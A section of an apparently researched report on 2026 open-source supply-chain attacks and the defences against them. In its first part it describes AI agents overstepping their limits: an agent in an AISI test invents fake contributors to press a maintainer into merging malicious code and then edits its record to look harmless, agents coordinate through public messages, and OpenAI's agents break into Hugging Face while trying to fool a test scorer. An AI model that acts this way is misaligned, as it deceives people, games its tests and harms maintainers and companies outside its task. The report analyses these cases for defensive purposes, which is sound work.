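### The fake contributors in AISI's test

The case closest to XZ Utils came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Between 25 and 28 July, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub to solve a test. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept its pull request. When someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

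AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the safety filters. It ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Mythos 5, which would mean that about 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included unauthorised actions. The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found them.

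In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it had to go beyond the permitted targets to solve the test. But AISI says agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

AISI found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The team was using general network monitoring, not a system that watched the agents' actions.

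This is the first well-documented case of an AI agent inventing contributors to get malicious code into a project. It is evidence that a model can try this method without a person planning it, but also that the method is hard to carry out well. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning Lasse Collin's trust with useful work, whereas the agent had three days and gave the maintainer little reason to trust it. AISI nevertheless warns that in several cases only alert individuals prevented a worse outcome, and Robinson thinks overworked volunteers may not be able to stay that alert.

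### How the four cases compare

| Case | Who started it | What the agents were after | Confirmed damage | How long before someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hackerbot-claw | An unknown person | Control of projects' pipelines and keys | Code run in at least three projects; Trivy's releases deleted | The OpenSSF issued its warning the day after the attacks ended |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, as a test | A way to fool the scorer | 41 servers, four private code repositories and five customer datasets | About two days for Hugging Face; nine for OpenAI |
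| PyPI | Anthropic and Irregular, as a test | A hidden piece of text | 15 systems ran the package; one company's database entered | About an hour for PyPI; Anthropic found out in its July review |
| AISI | AISI, as a test | The solution to a security exercise | None found | Up to three days |

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious by almost any measure, and the one people controlled least. With hackerbot-claw, a person probably chose the kind of target and may have done more. In AISI's test and on PyPI, a person had at least told the agent to attack something. The agents in ExploitGym also had instructions to attack, but each had its own program to exploit. Breaking into another company became a shared project that no person had assigned.

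Scale explains some of the difference. Mythos 5 worked alone on PyPI for at most a day and a half, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents could build on one another's discoveries. If only one agent in a thousand would have found the way into Hugging Face, a company running a single agent would probably never have had the problem, but here 1,200 agents were sharing messages and only one had to find it.

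Hugging Face and PyPI both stopped an attack before the AI company responsible knew about it. AI developers can more easily spot such behaviour because they can read everything their models write, but in July they were not looking closely enough. The lack of a human attacker made little practical difference to the victims. Hugging Face still had to replace its keys, rebuild its servers and call the police, and until 20 July it could not tell whether criminals were responsible.

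### Does an attack nobody ordered fit Robinson's forecast?

Robinson had "bad guys" in mind, and Techzine's account of his views describes attackers who have plenty of resources and stand to make money. OpenAI's agents had the resources. OpenAI gave some of them far more computing time to reason than its customers can buy, and they found several previously unknown flaws. But there were no bad guys in the usual sense, because nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face and nobody stood to make money from it.

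His words to TFiR are still broad enough to include such a case. Heartbleed and Log4Shell also began with mistakes by people who meant no harm, but those mistakes left flaws for others to exploit, while OpenAI's mistake led directly to a break-in. A closer parallel is the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that got out of control and disabled thousands of computers. Schneier makes this comparison and asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the American computer fraud law they used against the worm's creator.

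When Robinson discussed the news that "the robot escaped" in August, he thought the most likely cause was that companies had failed to secure their AI systems. Anthropic was explaining its own incidents the same way at the time. Its later findings suggest that better security would have contained the models but would not have made them less likely to attempt attacks.

The lack of criminal intent also limited the harm the agents did. They were trying to pass a test, so at Hugging Face they took the few datasets that seemed relevant and ignored the rest. A ransomware gang with the same access would have had good reason to look for customers' secrets, or to alter a popular model that thousands of businesses download. The damage therefore doesn't show how much harm attackers with those abilities could do.

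The hackerbot-claw attack is a better guide to deliberate misuse, though it was less impressive technically. If the account told the truth about its model, the operator used one that anybody could pay for. Exploiting well-known mistakes in projects' settings was enough to delete years of releases from a security tool that other projects relied on. None of the four cases combined an operator who wanted to do harm with the abilities that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face.

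## What is being done to prevent or limit such an attack?

According to Techzine, the OpenSSF is trying to make a major breach less severe because preventing one entirely is impossible. Registries, companies and governments added many other protections in 2026. One of the simplest, waiting a few days before installing a new release, would have blocked many of the year's best-known malicious packages. But waiting makes an accidental flaw like Log4Shell worse, because users need the release that fixes it immediately. Protection against such flaws depends on maintainers fixing them and users installing the fixes, and both are still slow.

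### Money for maintainers

On 17 March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OpenSSF manages the money with Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for security work on open source.

Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* sets a target of helping at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI security tools before attackers can easily get the same abilities. The new funding of $12.5 million works out at $1,250 per project. The year before, Alpha-Omega spent $1.25 million on just over 60 security audits, or about $20,000 each. At that price, the new funding would pay for roughly 600 audits, so the target is realistic only if AI makes the work far cheaper. AI has already made it far cheaper to find flaws, but people still have to check and fix them.

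The clearest results come from Drupal, a program for building websites. In *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative*, Farriss explains that Alpha-Omega's grant pays for part of the time of one person who writes fixes, two who review them, and one who looks after Drupal's servers. Drupal decided against hiring a single full-time engineer, who would probably have found flaws faster than volunteers could review the fixes. The team promised to resolve at least eight security issues in six months, and resolved ten in six weeks. According to Alpha-Omega, it dealt with 256 AI-assisted advisories in the five months to the end of October. It isn't clear how many of these the volunteers would have managed without the grant, or whether the grant came out of the $12.5 million.

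All the donors make AI models or sell access to them. As an example of the problem the money should address, AWS cites the flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, another donor. It is reasonable for these companies to pay for some of the work their products create, but they would also gain customers from another of Alpha-Omega's targets, teaching 100,000 maintainers to use AI tools. Greg Kroah-Hartman warned in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He expected more from the OpenSSF's practical help with sorting reports.

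Much of the other support is credits for using a donor's model. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to that programme, whose members include Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase as well as open-source developers. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later added $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, and that it had earlier donated $4 million directly. Volunteers can use credits to search for flaws, but not to replace the wages they lose if they take time off work to fix them.

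### Clearer rules and free tools

The guide that Robinson wrote with Chris Aniszczyk and David Wheeler in May recommends that projects publish rules for security reports and for contributions made with AI. It describes fixes as "more important than findings." A project can require a private demonstration of the flaw, a proposed fix and a test to stop the flaw from returning.

The guide also suggests that maintainers write down how people should use the software and which settings are unsafe. They can then quickly reject reports about combinations of options that no real program would use. Such reports are a common complaint at curl. Writing this down should save time, but the guide does not measure how much.

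Rules on AI are hard to enforce because, according to the guide, nobody can reliably recognise an AI-written contribution. People who sent reports to curl soon stopped admitting that they had used AI. A limit on open pull requests, such as curl's limit of two per person, works better because a computer can enforce it without relying on people's honesty. But it only reduces the number of pull requests, and an attacker needs just one.

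The guide lists free tools, including the flaw-finding systems from DARPA's competition and Kusari Inspector, which checks pull requests automatically. The CNCF (2026), the Linux Foundation's organisation for cloud software, co-published the guide and hopes that such checks will catch problems before they take up a maintainer's time. But maintainers also have to trust every tool they add to a build pipeline, and attackers used one such tool, the security scanner Trivy, to reach LiteLLM.

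Aniszczyk and colleagues say most open-source developers lack access to the AI tools that researchers use to find flaws in the developers' code. Giving everyone the strongest models would also help attackers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a compromise in which users cannot instruct the model directly and receive only particular results, such as a security alert or a fix. This is a sensible way to share a dangerous model, though a maintainer still has to check the fix.

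In November, the OpenSSF published another guide, on using AI to find and fix flaws. In a survey the OpenSSF supported, 58% of teams said they released code faster than security reviewers could keep up (OpenSSF, 2026). More advice on finding flaws won't help those teams much if they have no time to act on it.

### Deciding which contributors to trust

In a vouching system, a newcomer can submit changes only after an established contributor has vouched for the newcomer. An AI agent can write a useful change in minutes, but it would also have to persuade a person to risk their reputation by vouching for it. If a newcomer turns out to be a fraud, the project can re-examine everyone who vouched for them and everyone they vouched for.

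Vouching would probably have stopped the agent in AISI's test, which had three days and no supporters except people it had invented. It would have done little against Jia Tan, who contributed useful work for two years before the XZ Utils attack. The AI agent Kai Gritun, whose harmless changes passed human review, could probably have earned a recommendation too.

An identity check relies on something harder to fake, such as a passport or a meeting in person. Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, has long expected existing members to confirm who a new developer is. The XZ Utils backdoor still reached Debian's testing branch, because it came from an outside project whose co-maintainer Debian had never checked. Identity checks can also fail when a state gives its agents genuine documents in false names.

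Both systems have drawbacks. Curl accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, and a strict vouching rule would have turned away anyone who didn't already know a contributor. Identity checks exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as programmers living under a repressive government. They also leave a volunteer project holding copies of passports, which are a target for thieves.

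A reasonable compromise is to let anyone propose a change and check only the people who can approve or publish one. Jia Tan became dangerous as a co-maintainer, and a check at that point would have affected one person instead of every contributor. This wouldn't protect a project whose real maintainer is deceived, as happened at axios. The blog Adventures in Nodeland, written by a maintainer of part of Node.js, describes a campaign that tried to get him and many other well-known JavaScript maintainers to install fake "review software". He noticed that the messages were too polished and too urgent.

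### What registries have changed

The OpenSSF runs a working group with npm, NuGet, Maven Central and Crates.io, the registry for the Rust language. Once somebody has recorded a malicious package, ordinary scanners can recognise it. However, maintainers on smaller code-hosting sites lack the scanning available on GitHub or GitLab, according to Techzine. The records also don't protect people who install a package before anyone has recorded it. To shorten the time before malicious packages are recorded, npm began in July to scan packages for malware when they are published, as Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends*.

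Registries are also trying to make stolen keys less useful. Under the older system, a project stores a key that may work for months, and anyone who copies it can publish. Trusted publishing replaces the stored key with a check on where a release comes from:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and which release script may publish the package.
2. When the script runs, the company hosting the pipeline issues a signed statement of which repository and script it is.
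3. The registry compares the statement with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, the registry issues a key that works for a short time and only for that package.

Trusted publishing exchanges proof of identity for a short-lived credential, according to Datadog Security Labs. It could well have prevented the LiteLLM attack. If LiteLLM had used it and run Trivy separately from its release script, there would have been no stored publishing key for the attackers to take.

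A provenance record comes with a package and shows which code and pipeline produced it. For XZ Utils, such a record could have exposed the difference between the release archive and the public source code. But a record is useful only if someone reads it. Aniszczyk and colleagues make a similar point about digital signatures, which help "only when verified".

The attack on Red Hat's packages in June passed both checks. The attacker used a maintainer's hijacked account to put a fake release script on a temporary branch, a side copy of the project's code, which avoided the protections on Red Hat's main branch. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm checked the script's filename but accepted it from any branch. npm therefore issued a key, which the attacker used to publish more than 30 malicious packages with valid provenance records. The records correctly named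 the temporary branch, but nobody looked at them.

The TanStack attackers also used a temporary key. These keys expire quickly so that a thief can't save one for later, but the attackers needed only six minutes.

### The flaw in trusted publishing

The security company Bloom found a different weakness, which it called SlugFest. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number as well as a name, but npm's trusted publishing relied on the name. If a project moves and someone else registers its old name, npm could accept the new owner's pipeline as the original, so an attacker wouldn't need to steal a key or password.

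More than 1,500 packages were vulnerable, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). Together they had over 10 million downloads, an average of fewer than 7,000 each, while axios alone has more than 100 million a week. Bloom says it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of them, but a vulnerable package is not necessarily malicious. Although these particular packages were not important, the flaw was serious because it was in a system that npm recommends as the safer choice.

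GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw. BoostSecurity Labs credits Tal Skverer with first disclosing the general problem, the reuse of old names, in February 2025. GitHub first tried joining the owner's name and permanent number with a hyphen. Since names can contain hyphens and numbers, one account's name could exactly match another owner's name and number combined. GitHub withdrew the feature about an hour after a researcher reported this, and later used the @ sign instead.

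Since October, an npm trusted-publishing setting also expires if nobody successfully publishes with it within 48 hours of its creation (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*). A setting that a maintainer creates and then forgets no longer stays open indefinitely.

### Making a person approve each release

With staged publishing, a pipeline can submit a release to npm, but a maintainer must approve it with a two-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity) before it becomes public. In September, npm introduced keys that can submit releases but not publish them, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026).

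This could protect against worms better than trusted publishing can. A worm that steals such a key can put a malicious release in the queue, but the release can't infect anyone until a person approves it. The method relies on the maintainer noticing that they didn't make the release. It also offers less protection in a case like axios, where the attackers controlled the maintainer's computer and might have used it to approve the release or tricked him into approving it.

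Staged publishing is still optional. npm aims in January 2027 to stop keys that skip the two-factor login from publishing directly, which is too late to prevent an attack in 2026. The new keys can still change which version users get by default, so a thief could perhaps send people back to an old version with a known flaw.

Nesbitt lists smaller changes at other registries. NuGet cut the maximum life of its keys from 365 days to 30. A key stolen at a random point in its life now has about 15 days left on average instead of about 180, though TeamPCP needed only five days to get from Trivy to LiteLLM. PyPI no longer lets anyone add files to a release more than 14 days old, which protects users who have pinned an old version because they trust it.

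npm 12, released on 8 July, stopped packages from automatically running scripts when someone installs them. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, recommends this and similar changes but warns that they are "not complete defenses". The worm in MemTensor's packages, for example, waited until somebody used the package.

### Waiting before installing a new release

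Malicious releases of popular packages are usually removed quickly, so users can avoid most of them by waiting before installing new releases. For example, a bank might set its installation tool to ignore any release less than three days old. Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious version of a library at 10:00 on Monday, and the registry removes it two hours and 32 minutes later, which is how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were online. The bank's tool would not consider that version until 10:00 on Thursday, so the bank avoids it even if nobody there knows about the attack.

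The same setting would have blocked the malicious versions of axios, which were available for just under three hours, and those of Microsoft's Agent Framework, which were available for about 45 minutes. It might not have blocked the malicious versions of MemTensor's packages, because the registries took up to five days to remove them all. It would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for about a month.

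Waiting to install new releases can also protect people who don't wait, by slowing worms. For example, a worm might spread from each infected maintainer to three others. If 80% of maintainers wait three days and the registry removes the malicious versions in that time, each infection leads to only 0.6 new ones on average. The worm then dies out after infecting about 1.5 more maintainers for each one infected at the start. In this example, the worm stops growing once two-thirds of maintainers wait.

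Malware that scanners can't recognise would last longer if fewer people installed new packages early, because people sometimes discover malware by installing it. Researchers found the LiteLLM attack when the malware crashed a machine that had installed it. Security companies could still find other malware, since they download new packages immediately to test them, as they apparently did with the one Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI.

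Waiting to install a new release is riskier when it fixes a dangerous flaw. Attackers made nearly a million attempts to exploit Log4Shell in the first 72 hours, so a company that waited three days for the fix would have been exposed throughout. AI adds to the risk because models can now turn some fixes into working attacks within hours.

Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, made a three-day wait its default in August. Nesbitt reports that Dependabot and two other tools can lift the wait for a fix when somebody publishes a security advisory about the older version. If a company received 20 security fixes a year, waiting three days for each would add 60 days of exposure, counting each flaw separately. If 15 of the fixes came with an advisory, the exception would cut this to 15 days.

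The other five are a problem because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing them, as Anthropic found when it tracked its own reports. Attackers might also abuse the exception by publishing a false advisory from a hijacked account, so someone trustworthy has to check advisories before tools act on them. Even so, a three-day wait with an exception for urgent fixes is a good default for most companies, especially those that take weeks to install fixes anyway.

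The setting works only if the installation tool applies it. After an attack on Nx, its developers found that an old version of one such tool, pnpm, had ignored the waiting period. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now report an error when they don't recognise a setting, so users are less likely to think they're protected when they aren't.

### Fixed versions and lists of components

Pinning protected many users from the malicious LiteLLM versions. Users also need to pin the tools in their build pipelines, such as Trivy. In 2026, Dependabot, Renovate and pnpm added ways to track or update these tools the same way as other dependencies.

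A software bill of materials lists every package and version in a product. It can't prevent an attack, but companies can use it to find out whether they have been affected. When Log4Shell appeared, a company with complete and current lists could have searched them for Log4j instead of searching all its software.

For a brief attack like the one on axios, the company also needs to know what its pipelines downloaded between 00:21 and 03:15 UTC on 31 March. A list that describes only the finished product may not help, because the malicious version could have copied the company's keys before a later build replaced it. Such lists also often leave out tools like Trivy that run during the build but aren't part of the product.

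### Repairing the code

Project Glasswing has produced many repairs, but mostly where the people who find a flaw can also fix it. By 22 May, companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had fixed only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and careful coordination.

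By 2 November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of 5,087 reports (71%) but had fixed only 629 of the flaws, according to Anthropic's dashboard. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, according to Anthropic's May figures, but that average can't include flaws that were still unfixed.

Several groups formed in 2026 to speed up repairs. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes five from the private sector and one from the US government.

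| Project | Who started it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | May |
| Athena | The security company Chainguard | Mid-June |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's group for finance | June |
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation | End of June |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | July |
| Gold Eagle | The US government | July |

Lightwell is backed by $5 billion, 400 times the March grants to the Linux Foundation. But it is meant to protect Red Hat's business customers, and other users will benefit only if the fixes also reach the original projects. Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks had used AI models to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix". Unlike banks, the maintainers of the affected libraries usually can't pay for help with fixes.

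Gold Eagle is meant to become a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and coordinates the fixes. If everyone used it, it could reduce duplicate reports to maintainers such as OpenSSL's security team, which told Infosecurity Magazine that its messages had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. But with six new groups, maintainers may hear about the same flaw from several of them, and a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for thieves.

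Chainguard has also proposed maintained forks, which are separate copies of projects that a company would keep fixing when the original maintainers can't. This would suit abandoned libraries, because users could switch to the fork and continue to get fixes.

Aniszczyk and colleagues are wary of forks. They expect the Cyber Resilience Act to push manufacturers into making their own copies of projects if maintainers can't meet the Act's deadlines. Users could then struggle to tell which copy is safe, and each manufacturer would have to keep its copy up to date without the original community's help. One well-run, well-known fork is much better than many private ones. But it gives the company that runs it great power, so an attacker who stole the company's publishing keys could reach the users of every project it had taken over.

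### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. Someone states exactly what a program must never do, then writes a mathematical proof that it can't, and a computer checks every step of the proof. This used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

A false statement can't have a valid proof, so programmers must first fix any bug that breaks the rule they want to prove.

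A proof covers only the properties that someone chose to state. For example, a proof that a program can't crash from a memory error while running one task at a time doesn't rule out errors when several tasks run together.

Heartbleed was a memory error, so trying to prove that the relevant part of OpenSSL had no such errors could have exposed it. A similar proof for Log4j would not have exposed Log4Shell, because Log4j was doing what its developers had designed it to do when it looked up an address. Proofs about a library's public code also don't protect someone who installs a malicious version of it.

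Formal verification would be most useful for small, widely used libraries that handle data from strangers, such as those for encryption or compression.

### Which measures would have stopped the attacks?

The table compares the main kinds of attack in 2026 with XZ Utils and Log4Shell, the older cases that Robinson had in mind.

| Attack | What would probably have helped | What would have done little |
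|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, through a stolen key | Waiting, pinning or trusted publishing | Vouching, because the attackers never posed as contributors |
| Axios, through a deceived maintainer | Waiting or pinning | Identity checks, because the maintainer was genuine |
| TanStack and Red Hat, through their pipelines | Waiting, or a person approving each release | Trusted publishing, which issued the keys the attackers used |
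| ChainDrop and other worms | Waiting by most maintainers, or approval of each release | Component lists, except for finding out who was infected |
| Malicious skills | Scanners that understand written instructions | A three-day wait, because the skills stayed up for weeks |
| XZ Utils, through a trusted contributor | Checks before sharing control, and provenance records that someone reads | A three-day wait |
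| Log4Shell, through an accidental flaw | Finding the flaw first, component lists and fast updates | Waiting, which would have delayed the fix |

Hackerbot-claw exploited unsafe pipeline settings, so projects could have stopped it by correcting those settings, as the OpenSSF advised in its March warning. None of the measures in the table would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's servers, because the agents did not get in through a package.

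Waiting is less effective against slopsquatting. An attacker can register a package name that an AI model invented and leave a harmless package there for a week, until the tool accepts it. If the attacker then adds malicious code in a new version, the three-day wait applies again, but a package that was malicious from the start would get through if the scanners missed it.
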